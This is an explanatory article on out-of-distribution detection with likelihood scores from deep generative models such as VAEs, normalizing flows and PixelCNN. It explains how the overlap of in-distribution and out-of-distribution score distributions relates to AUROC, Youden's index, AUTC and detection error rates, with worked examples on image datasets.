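# Overlap of in-distribution and out-of-distribution likelihood scores in deep generative models, and whether training can reduce it

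## Likelihood scores and the models that produce them

A deep generative model is one or more neural networks that learn a probability distribution from examples, usually to generate new ones. Many such models can also compute the likelihood of a given image, which is the probability density that the learned distribution assigns to it. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to use this kind of score to recognise inputs unlike those in the training set.

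Detecting out-of-distribution inputs matters wherever people act on a network's outputs. A classifier can only choose among the classes it knows, and its confidence is a poor guide to whether the choice is right. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a network that misclassifies a handwritten digit with high confidence once the digit is rotated. A detector could reject such inputs before they reach the classifier.

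### The detection task

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other source. The model trains only on ID data, and its designers do not know what kind of OOD data to expect. After training, the detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each new input $x$ and rejects the input if $s(x)$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. Judging a batch of inputs from one source would be easier, because averages fluctuate less than single scores, but Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) point out in *Likelihood Regret* that applications normally need a decision on a single input.

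Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the task as dividing the space of possible inputs into inliers and outliers so that the inliers hold most of the probability, say 95%. Infinitely many divisions satisfy that condition. With a bell curve, one could discard exactly 5% by removing both tails, one tail, or even a sliver around the mean. The usual choice is to keep the points whose density exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. In practice, one can set $\lambda$ to the 5th percentile of the model's scores on ID inputs it did not train on. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of ID inputs as OOD, but this choice of $\lambda$ does not determine how many OOD inputs it will catch.

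### Why unfamiliar inputs should have low density

The idea goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which used neural networks to monitor oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error in networks in routine use, and proposed a quantitative measure of novelty to accompany the network's output.

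Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, set out his reasoning as a choice between two distributions. An input comes either from the training distribution, with density $p(x)$, or from a distribution of novel data. Suppose novel inputs turn up with probability $\alpha$. Nobody knows their density, so Bishop took it to be a constant $c$, spread evenly over a large region. Bayes' rule then gives

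$$P(\text{novel}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha c}{\alpha c+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)}.$$

On the right, only $p(x)$ depends on the input, and the probability of novelty falls as $p(x)$ rises. Rejecting every input that is more likely novel than not therefore means rejecting every input whose density $p(x)$ is below the threshold $\alpha c/(1-\alpha)$.

This argument is usually accompanied by a more intuitive one, that the training set had few examples where density is low, so a network's output there rests on little evidence. Zhang and Wischik object that low density is not the same as a lack of samples, since the number of samples in a region depends on its volume as well as its density. The constant $c$ is also a large assumption. It represents ignorance about which inputs will arrive, but real OOD inputs, such as photographs of house numbers, are far from uniformly distributed over all possible pixel arrays.

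Maximum-likelihood training seemed to support the argument. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training set, which is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true data distribution $p^*$ to the model. The KL divergence between two distributions, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q-\log p]$, is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. A density must integrate to one, so raising it at the training points means lowering it elsewhere. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give this as the naive reason to expect OOD data to receive lower likelihoods. But the training objective contains only ID inputs, so it does not specify where else the density should fall.

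Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, note that a sufficiently flexible model trained to maximise likelihood without any restraint would end up as a set of spikes on the training examples, with zero density for every other input, in-distribution or not. The ID scores in a detection experiment therefore normally come from a held-out test set, because separating the training images from everything else would show only that the model had memorised them.

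### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

A probability density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, so its value at a single point can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 3.99 at its mean. Pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could become arbitrarily high at those values. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained all their models with a little random noise added to the inputs, which spreads each value over an interval and brings the density closer to a probability. They kept the term "log-likelihood" for the resulting log-density, even for inputs from a dataset the model was not trained on, and that usage has persisted.

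An image's density also depends on the coordinates used to represent it. Dividing every pixel value by 256 multiplies the density by 256 for each dimension, which shifts all log-likelihoods equally and doesn't change how images rank. A nonlinear transformation, such as the gamma correction that many image formats apply, stretches some parts of the space more than others and can change which of two images has the higher density. Because the images themselves are the same in either set of coordinates, Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density threshold can fail even when the model has learned the training density perfectly. Their objection concerns continuous densities, since relabelling the values of discrete pixels doesn't change an image's probability.

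Image log-likelihoods are large negative numbers that grow with the size of the picture, so researchers usually report bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x)=\frac{-\log p(x)}{d\,\log 2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and the logarithms are natural. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ dimensions. Xiao and colleagues measured an average of 4.12 bits per dimension for a variational autoencoder on held-out images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. That is $4.12\times3{,}072\approx12{,}657$ bits per image, or a log-likelihood of about $-8{,}773$ in natural units (nats). Small differences on this scale are enormous for a single image: 0.1 bits per dimension comes to 307 bits, a factor of $2^{307}$ in likelihood.

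A distribution that treats all 256 values of every pixel as equally likely gives every image a score of 8 bits per dimension. This is the pixel version of Bishop's constant density. If novel and familiar inputs were equally common, his rule would reject only images that score above 8, and almost none would. Images of random noise averaged 5.98 under the same autoencoder, which is worse than the CIFAR-10 images, as Bishop would expect, but still well below 8. Researchers therefore usually set the threshold from the ID scores, which keeps Bishop's ordering of inputs but not his cut-off.

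### Models with an exact likelihood

Autoregressive models and normalizing flows compute the likelihood exactly. An autoregressive model puts the dimensions in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it, so that $\log p(x)=\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. PixelCNN, the usual example for images, sums 3,072 such terms for a CIFAR-10 image. A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $f$ to map the image to a vector of the same size, which is modeled with a simple density $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is then $\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|$, where the second term accounts for how $f$ stretches or compresses volume. Computing the determinant would be slow for an arbitrary function. Flows such as Glow make it fast by leaving half of the dimensions unchanged in each layer and using them to compute a scale and a shift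 for the other half, so that the layer's log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, PixelCNN averaged 3.57 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and Glow averaged 4.05.

### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has no such formula, so its likelihood is harder to compute. The model starts from a vector $z$ of latent variables, which are unobserved numbers meant to summarise an image. There are usually far fewer latent variables than pixels. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, used 64 for images of 784 pixels. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution of the latent variables before any image is seen, and is normally a standard Gaussian. A neural network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x\mid z)$. In the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues, the decoder outputs a probability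 for each of the 256 possible values of each pixel. Other VAEs use a Gaussian around a predicted image.

Prior and decoder together define the likelihood of an image,

$$p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

an average over every way in which the model could have produced it. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic decoder. Drawing values of $z$ from the prior and averaging does not help much either, since nearly all of them decode to something quite unlike $x$ and contribute next to nothing.

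The encoder makes the problem manageable. It is a second network, which takes the image and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and so a Gaussian $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ over the values of $z$ that could plausibly have given rise to this image. Averaging over the encoder's distribution instead of the prior, with a correction for the change, leaves the integral as it was:

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\right].$$

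The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise this bound over the training set. The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact posterior $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, so it is tight only if the two distributions match.

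Alemi and colleagues name the parts of the bound after their counterparts in the theory of data compression. The distortion $D$ is the expected negative log-probability of the image under the decoder, and the rate $R$ is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior. They define both as averages over a dataset, but each has a value for a single input as well, and

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=-D(x)-R(x).$$

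If we imagine sending the image to someone who has the decoder, the rate is the amount of information needed to send the latent variables, and the distortion is the amount needed to send the details that the decoder still gets wrong. For a latent variable with a standard Gaussian prior, encoder mean $\mu$ and encoder standard deviation $\sigma$, the rate is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. When $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the encoder's distribution is the same as the prior and the rate is zero. When $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the encoder specifies an unusual value precisely and the rate is 3.8 nats.

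A closer estimate of the likelihood is available at some expense. The importance-weighted bound draws $K$ samples $z^1,\dots,z^K$ from the encoder's distribution and averages before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z^k)\,p(z^k)}{q_\phi(z^k\mid x)}\right].$$

With $K=1$ this is the ELBO again, and as $K$ grows it rises towards the true log-likelihood. For example, if the logarithms of two samples' ratios are $-8{,}770$ and $-8{,}780$, the average of the logarithms is $-8{,}775$, whereas the logarithm of the average is about $-8{,}770.7$, because the larger ratio dominates the average. The choice of estimate can matter for detection because the encoder was trained only on ID images. Its approximation may be poorer on OOD images, and their ELBO scores would then be too low even where the model's actual likelihood is not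 low.

### Weighting the rate

The ordinary VAE counts a nat of rate and a nat of distortion equally. A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the rate by a factor β during training and maximises

$$-D-\beta R .$$

Setting β to 1 gives the ELBO. The penalty on information in the latent variables grows with β, so changing β alters what the encoder and decoder learn.

β belongs to the training objective, and it need not appear in the score. Once training is over, one can still compute the unweighted ELBO of any image, or its importance-weighted bound, and the result is an estimate of the likelihood under whatever model the weighted training produced. Using $-D-\beta R$ as the score is a different experiment. Take one image with a distortion of 100 nats and a rate of 20, and another with a distortion of 110 and a rate of 5. The unweighted ELBO puts the second image ahead, at $-115$ against $-120$.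 With β at 0.1 in the score the order flips, to $-110.5$ against $-102$, and no network has changed. Nor is the weighted quantity always a bound: for β of 1 or more it stays below the log-likelihood, since the rate cannot be negative, but for smaller values it can rise above it. If an experimenter changes β in training and in the score at once, a change in detection could come from either.

### The datasets

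Experiments on these questions mostly use small images, and treat one dataset as ID and another, converted to the same dimensions, as OOD. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, shoes and bags. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of the digits on buildings, also 32 by 32. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters crop and shrink to the size they need.

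People can easily tell a shoe from a digit, or a horse from a house number. By Bishop's reasoning, a model that has learned a dataset of one kind well should give clearly lower likelihoods to images of the other. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) makes this expectation conditional on the model approximating the true density well enough. Deep models appeared to meet that condition by 2018, but that year Nalisnick and colleagues reported pairs of datasets for which the unfamiliar images got the higher likelihoods. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each model and pair of datasets, whether the scores of ID and OOD images separate and, if so, whether the OOD scores are lower, so that the threshold can catch them.

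## How the overlap of two score distributions is measured

An experiment on OOD detection produces two lists of scores, one for held-out ID images and one for images from another dataset. One can plot each list as a curve that shows how often each score occurs. These curves, $f_I$ for the ID scores and $f_O$ for the OOD scores, are probability densities over a single number, whereas the model's own density $p_\theta(x)$ is over images.

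Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, use the term "likelihood overlap problem" for cases where the two curves cover much the same range. In their example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 fails to flag most SVHN images. They also observe that the problem is not symmetric. A model trained on one dataset may hardly detect a second, while the same architecture trained on the second detects the first with high accuracy. They report AUROCs and F1 scores, which measure detection rather than overlap. Most papers report AUROC, so readers interested in overlap have to work out what an AUROC implies about it.

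### The overlap coefficient

The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\{f_I(s),f_O(s)\}\,ds .$$

The overlap coefficient is the area under whichever of the two distribution curves is lower at each score. Each curve encloses an area of 1, so the coefficient runs from 0 for distributions with no scores in common to 1 for identical distributions. Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*, trace the measure to work by Weitzman in 1970. They use it to judge medical tests, where less overlap between healthy and diseased people means a better test.

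Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, state that the overlap area stays the same under any strictly increasing, differentiable transformation of the scores. Reversing the score axis does not change the area either. A model's log-likelihoods and its bits per dimension therefore have the same overlap. However, the coordinate changes that Le Lan and Dinh worried about can affect the overlap, because they shift each image's log-likelihood by a different amount.

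The coefficient has a direct connection to error rates. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, $\min(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b)-\tfrac12|a-b|$. Putting the two densities in for $a$ and $b$ and integrating gives

$$\mathrm{OVL}=1-\frac12\int |f_I(s)-f_O(s)|\,ds = 1-\mathrm{TV}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, and Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, call this relation Scheffé's identity. The total variation distance is also the largest gap in probability that the two distributions can show on any set $A$ of scores:

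$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_A\,[P_I(A)-P_O(A)].$$

The set that achieves the maximum contains every score where $f_I$ is higher than $f_O$. Adding any other score would shrink the gap or leave it unchanged.

Now suppose a detector accepts an input when its score falls in $A$ and rejects it otherwise. It is right about a share $P_I(A)$ of the ID inputs and a share $1-P_O(A)$ of the OOD inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares, so

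$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,[P_I(A)-P_O(A)]\;\le\;1-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OVL}.$$

The overlap is the lowest possible sum of the two error rates. An overlap of 0.2 therefore allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.9, and with an overlap of 1, no classification based on the score can do better than chance.

A detector may fall short of this upper limit, because reaching it requires knowing $f_O$, which is unknown in OOD detection. The limit also applies only to rules that use this particular score. Identical images always get the same score, and very different images can too, so the scores overlap at least as much as the two distributions of images do, and possibly much more.

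Measuring the overlap of the image distributions themselves is impractical. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier work showing that computing it exactly is #P-hard even when all the dimensions are independent, so no efficient method is known. Using a single score per image makes the problem one-dimensional.

### Thresholds and rankings

A likelihood-based detector accepts every input whose score is above a single threshold $\lambda$. A common measure of its performance is the share of OOD inputs that pass when $\lambda$ is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call this the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, where "positive" means in-distribution.

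*What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection in graphs, defines the false-positive rate differently, as the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Suppose the ID scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 0.36 keeps 95% of the ID inputs but also accepts 43% of the OOD inputs. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs requires a threshold of 3.29, which rejects 90% of the ID inputs. The same detector therefore has a false-positive rate of 43% or 90%, depending on the definition. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found both conventions in the literature, along with some papers that don't specify which they use.

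AUROC avoids choosing a threshold. The abbreviation stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which one draws by sliding $\lambda$ across all scores and plotting the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted. As $\lambda$ moves down past a small interval of scores, the curve moves right by the share of OOD inputs in that interval, at a height equal to the share of ID inputs above it. The area is therefore

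$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\int P(S_I>\lambda)\,f_O(\lambda)\,d\lambda=P(S_I>S_O),$$

the probability that a random ID score $S_I$ exceeds a random OOD score $S_O$. With finite samples one can compute it by going through every pair of one ID and one OOD image, counting the pairs in the expected order, and adding half of the ties.

Youden's index comes from medical testing and uses the best single threshold:

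$$J=\max_\lambda\,[P_I(S>\lambda)-P_O(S>\lambda)].$$

This is the same maximisation as in the total variation distance, except that the set of accepted scores has to be everything above a threshold, so $J$ can never exceed $1-\mathrm{OVL}$. Whether the two are equal depends on how the curves cross. When $\lambda$ is at the far left, the detector accepts everything and the bracket is zero. Raising $\lambda$ removes ID inputs at the rate $f_I$ and OOD inputs at the rate $f_O$, so the bracket grows where $f_O>f_I$ and shrinks where $f_O<f_I$. If the curves cross only once and the OOD curve is higher on the left, the bracket is largest at the crossing. A threshold there accepts exactly the scores at which $f_I$ is higher, so $J=1-\mathrm{OVL}$. If the curves cross once but in the opposite order, the bracket is never positive and $J=0$, however small the overlap.

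Samawi, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *Notes on the Overlap Measure as an Alternative to the Youden Index*, worked out this relationship and argued that the overlap coefficient can do better than the index in some situations. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) omits the condition and gives $J=1-\mathrm{OVL}$ as a general identity. Martínez-Camblor (2023) disputes the overlap coefficient's advantage. He proves that it is equivalent to the Youden index of the optimal classification rule, and attributes the reported differences to the assumption that larger values are always stronger evidence for the same class. Both sides can be right, because the two measures carry the same information when a detector may accept any set of scores, but a detector with a single threshold can achieve only the one-sided $J$.

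### Worked examples with normal distributions

Normal distributions make the differences easy to calculate. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $d$ standard deviations, the curves cross halfway between the means, and

$$\mathrm{OVL}=2\,\Phi(-d/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the ID mean is the higher one, the difference $S_I-S_O$ is itself normal, with mean $d\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so $\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. A gap of one standard deviation gives an overlap of 0.617 and an AUROC of 0.760. A gap of two gives 0.317 and 0.921.

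| Score distributions | Overlap | Best balanced accuracy of any rule | AUROC | Youden's index | OOD accepted when 95% of ID pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID mean higher by 1, equal spread | 0.617 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.383 | 74% |
| ID mean higher by 2, equal spread | 0.317 | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.683 | 36% |
| ID mean lower by 1, equal spread | 0.617 | 0.691 | 0.240 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Equal means, ID standard deviation 1, OOD standard deviation 5 | 0.353 | 0.824 | 0.500 | 0.324 | 63% |

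Swapping the two distributions leaves their overlap at 0.617, but the OOD scores are now usually higher than the ID scores. AUROC falls to 0.240, and a threshold that keeps 95% of the ID inputs detects almost no OOD inputs. Someone who knew about this reversal in advance could reject high scores instead of low ones and recover a balanced accuracy of 0.691. A detector that still rejects low scores does worse than chance, and the overlap coefficient does not show this.

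If the ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 5, AUROC is exactly 0.5, as for identical distributions, yet the overlap is only about 0.35. The density curves cross 1.83 above and below the mean, with most ID scores between the crossings and most OOD scores outside them. A detector that cuts off 2.5% of the ID scores at each end and accepts only the middle range lets through 30% of the OOD inputs, compared with 63% for a single threshold with the same false alarm rate. Youden's index is half of $1-\mathrm{OVL}$ in this case, because a single threshold can reject only one of the two OOD tails.

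Two-sided rules, which also underlie tests of whether a likelihood is typical, detect fewer OOD inputs than a single threshold at the same false alarm rate when the OOD scores are low. In the example with a gap of two, a single threshold at the 5th percentile of the ID scores detects 64% of the OOD inputs. Moving half of the false alarms to the upper tail reduces that to 52%.

Two normal curves with different standard deviations always cross twice, as Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues show by solving for the crossing points, but the second crossing may make little difference. For example, normal distributions with means 2 and 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, respectively, cross at 0.76 and 4.57. Very few scores from either distribution lie above 4.57, so Youden's index (0.541) is close to $1-\mathrm{OVL}$ (0.547).

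The conversion between overlap and AUROC is exact only if one knows the shapes of the distributions, but some limits hold for all shapes. At every threshold, the share of ID inputs accepted exceeds the share of OOD inputs accepted by at most $1-\mathrm{OVL}$. That confines the ROC curve to a band around the diagonal, and the area under it to

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OVL}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{AUROC}\;\le\;1-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OVL}^2 .$$

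An AUROC of 0.921 therefore implies an overlap below 0.40 for any pair of distributions. An AUROC of 0.5 is compatible with any overlap, including zero. For example, if half of the OOD scores were below every ID score and the other half above, the AUROC would be 0.5 and the overlap would be zero.

In a thesis chapter on how well VAEs generalise to unseen data, Tonnaer uses AUROC to quantify the overlap of two ELBO densities. The chapter treats 0.5 as the optimal value, because a large overlap suggests that the model represents the new data as well as the training data. An AUROC of 0.5 supports this interpretation only alongside the density plot, since the same value could also come from new data whose ELBOs are much more widely spread.

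### Estimating overlap from samples

The true score distributions are unknown, so the overlap in a published figure is always an estimate. Histograms are a poor basis for this estimate because the result depends on the bin width. A single bin covering the whole axis gives an overlap of 1 for any two samples. With extremely narrow bins, few bins contain scores from both samples, and the overlap drops towards 0.

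Even with sensible bins, the measured overlap has an error that depends on the sample size. If two samples of $n$ scores each are drawn from the *same* distribution and sorted into $k$ equally likely bins, the true overlap is 1, but chance differences between the histograms lower the expected measured overlap to roughly $1-\sqrt{k/(\pi n)}$. With 20 bins, that is about 0.75 for 100 scores per sample and about 0.975 for 10,000. The error is therefore fairly small in experiments that use whole test sets, but an overlap measured on a hundred images is not comparable with one measured on ten thousand.

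Bar heights can also mislead if a plot shows raw counts. SVHN has 26,032 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so the SVHN histogram would cover 2.6 times the area. The shared region corresponds to the overlap coefficient only if each histogram has an area of 1.

Kernel density estimation replaces the bars with a smooth curve. It puts a small bump, usually a normal curve, on each observed score and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, plays the role of the bin width. Pastore and Calcagnì compare the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students, whose means differ little. The formula for normal distributions with equal variance gives an overlap of 0.91, while the kernel estimate is 0.66. They attribute the gap to the irregular shapes of the real distributions, which the formula does not account for. But some of the gap may be noise, because chance differences between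 small samples lower a kernel estimate, as they do a histogram estimate.

Smoothing tends to raise the estimated overlap, because wider kernels blur the differences between two curves. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, draw 30 values from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and 30 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 20. Their kernel estimate of the overlap is 0.46, while the exact value for the two distributions is 0.43. They warn that ordinary kernels are biased near the ends of a bounded range, because they assign probability to values that cannot occur.

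Calignano and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether an estimated overlap differs from 1 by more than chance. They shuffle the group labels many times, recompute the overlap after each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as low as the observed value. This accounts for the downward bias, which also affects the shuffled samples. But with test sets of 10,000 images, almost any difference will be statistically significant, while detection depends on how large the difference is.

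Youden's index, $J$, can be computed from the sorted scores without estimating densities, so it needs no bins or bandwidth. It is the greatest vertical distance by which the cumulative curve of the OOD scores rises above that of the ID scores. Since $J$ never exceeds $1-\mathrm{OVL}$, $1-J$ is an upper limit on the overlap, apart from sampling error.

### Rare tails and rare OOD inputs

The overlap coefficient depends mostly on the middle of the distributions, where most of the area is, but a detector's performance in use depends on the tails. In the example with a gap of two standard deviations, a threshold that rejects 5% of the ID inputs detects 64% of the OOD inputs. A threshold that rejects only 0.1% of the ID inputs detects 14%, although the overlap is 0.317 in both cases. The stricter threshold is also hard to place, because only ten scores in a test set of 10,000 ID images lie below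 it. Using a smoothed curve makes it even harder to place, because the curve's shape in this region depends as much on the bandwidth as on the data.

Unequal base rates cause a further difficulty. Benchmarks often use similar numbers of ID and OOD images, and all the measures so far give both groups equal weight. When a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is OOD, the lowest possible rate of errors overall is, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, the overlap of the two densities after multiplying each by its base rate:

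$$\text{lowest error rate}=\int\min\{(1-\alpha)f_I(s),\;\alpha f_O(s)\}\,ds .$$

When in-distribution and OOD inputs are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap coefficient. With a gap of one standard deviation, it is 31%. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, it falls to 1%, but the detector achieves this by accepting nearly every input.

Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector keeps its threshold at the 5th percentile of the ID scores, with a gap of two standard deviations. It catches 64 of the OOD inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about one alarm in nine is genuine. AUROC is still 0.921. For this reason, *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and recommends adding the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are genuine.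 But that area changes with the proportion of OOD inputs, so a value measured on a balanced benchmark does not apply when OOD inputs are rare.

### Should threshold sensitivity supplement AUROC?

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. Two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC of 1 even though one leaves a wide gap between the scores and the other almost none. Any threshold inside the gap separates the test set perfectly, but when the gap is tiny, a small error in placing the threshold causes misclassifications. They would therefore trust the detector with the wide gap more on data outside the benchmark.

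One proposed supplementary measure is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It uses scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating OOD inputs. One curve plots the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD at each threshold, and a second plots the share of OOD inputs missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves. A perfect detector, which gives every ID input a 0 and every OOD input a 1, has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has an AUTC of 0.5.

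One can simplify this measure considerably. The area under the curve $P(S_I>t)$ between 0 and 1 is just the mean ID score, and the area under the curve of missed OOD inputs is 1 minus the mean OOD score. So

$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\tfrac12\,\big[\,1-(\bar S_O-\bar S_I)\,\big],$$

where the bars denote means. AUTC depends only on how far apart the two average scores are, and it contains no information about the spread of the scores around them.

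Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested AUTC on two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, uses the adjusted confidence of an ordinary classifier, and SNGP replaces the classifier's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of objects, ODIN had the better AUROC (0.991 against 0.974) but the worse AUTC (0.336 against 0.264), because SNGP gave nearly all ID images scores close to 0.

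With a single threshold for all OOD datasets, set to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 50.9% of the SVHN images, although its AUROC on SVHN was 0.899. With a threshold chosen for SVHN, both error rates would have been 18.5%, but a threshold can't be tuned to OOD data that hasn't been seen yet. Using a different OOD dataset, CIFAR-100, to set the threshold reduced the missed SVHN images to 17.0% but raised the false alarms on CIFAR-10 to 19.6%.

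The main argument for AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the scores. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for OOD detection in reinforcement learning, prefers it as the main measure because it also does not change with the base rate. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) adds that AUROC avoids bias from an arbitrary choice of threshold and is the standard metric on the leaderboard of OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper in the field that left out AUROC.

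AUTC lacks this independence from scale, and they list its sensitivity to transformations of the score among its limitations. The limitation is serious for log-likelihoods, which have no natural range from 0 to 1 and so have to be rescaled, for instance by mapping the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose the two distributions have means of 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling, which gives an AUTC of 0.2. If a few extreme images stretch the range tenfold, the gap between the means shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.06 and AUTC rises to about 0.47, although the detector ranks the other images as before.

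AUTC can also favour the detector that makes more mistakes. Suppose one detector gives 80% of ID inputs a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, and gives 80% of OOD inputs a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. It gets 20% of each group wrong at every threshold, and its AUTC is 0.2. A second detector gives every ID input 0.45 and every OOD input 0.55. It makes no mistakes with a threshold of 0.5, but its AUTC is 0.45, which is worse because lower values are better.

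For likelihood scores, AUTC is not a good substitute for AUROC or the overlap coefficient. The experiment with ODIN better supports another recommendation by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, which is to fix one threshold without looking at the OOD test data and report both error rates for every OOD dataset. This requires no rescaling and shows the failure on SVHN more clearly than either summary figure does.

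A high AUROC can also come from a difference unrelated to novelty. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a detector that scores each moment of a simulated spacecraft landing. The detector's score drifted over time, so labelling the later part of each undisturbed flight as anomalous gave it an AUROC of 0.812. When the benchmark compared disturbed flights with undisturbed ones at matching moments, the detector's AUROC across the tests was 0.539. Image experiments run a similar risk if the two datasets differ in an incidental way, such as how the pictures were shrunk. Measured overlap has the same weakness because it also reflects any difference between the two lists of scores.

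### Overlap as a detector: the Overlap Index

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same integral to build a detector rather than to evaluate one. The method needs no generative model or likelihood. It compares one new input with a set of ID samples and computes a number that is high when the input resembles them.

They start from an upper bound on the overlap of two distributions and then let one of the "distributions" consist of the single input $x$. The resulting score is

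$$c(x)=1-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert}{2r_B}-\frac{1}{2r_B}\max_j\,(r_B-r_j)\,\big|g_j(x)-\bar g_j\big| .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the ID samples and $r_B$ is the greatest distance from the origin among the samples and $x$. The method divides the space around the origin into 100 shells of equal thickness. The function $g_j(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in shell $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar g_j$ is the share of ID samples in that shell, and $r_j$ is the greatest distance from the origin among the points in it. The score $c(x)$ is therefore lower when $x$ lies far from the ID mean and when its shell contains few ID samples, and the inner shells have more weight. The detector accepts the input if $c(x)$ reaches a threshold that the user sets.

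Despite its name, $c(x)$ does not estimate the overlap coefficient. A single point shares no area with a continuous density, so the true overlap is zero for every input, familiar or not. The bound holds, but inputs differ only in how far the bound lies above zero.

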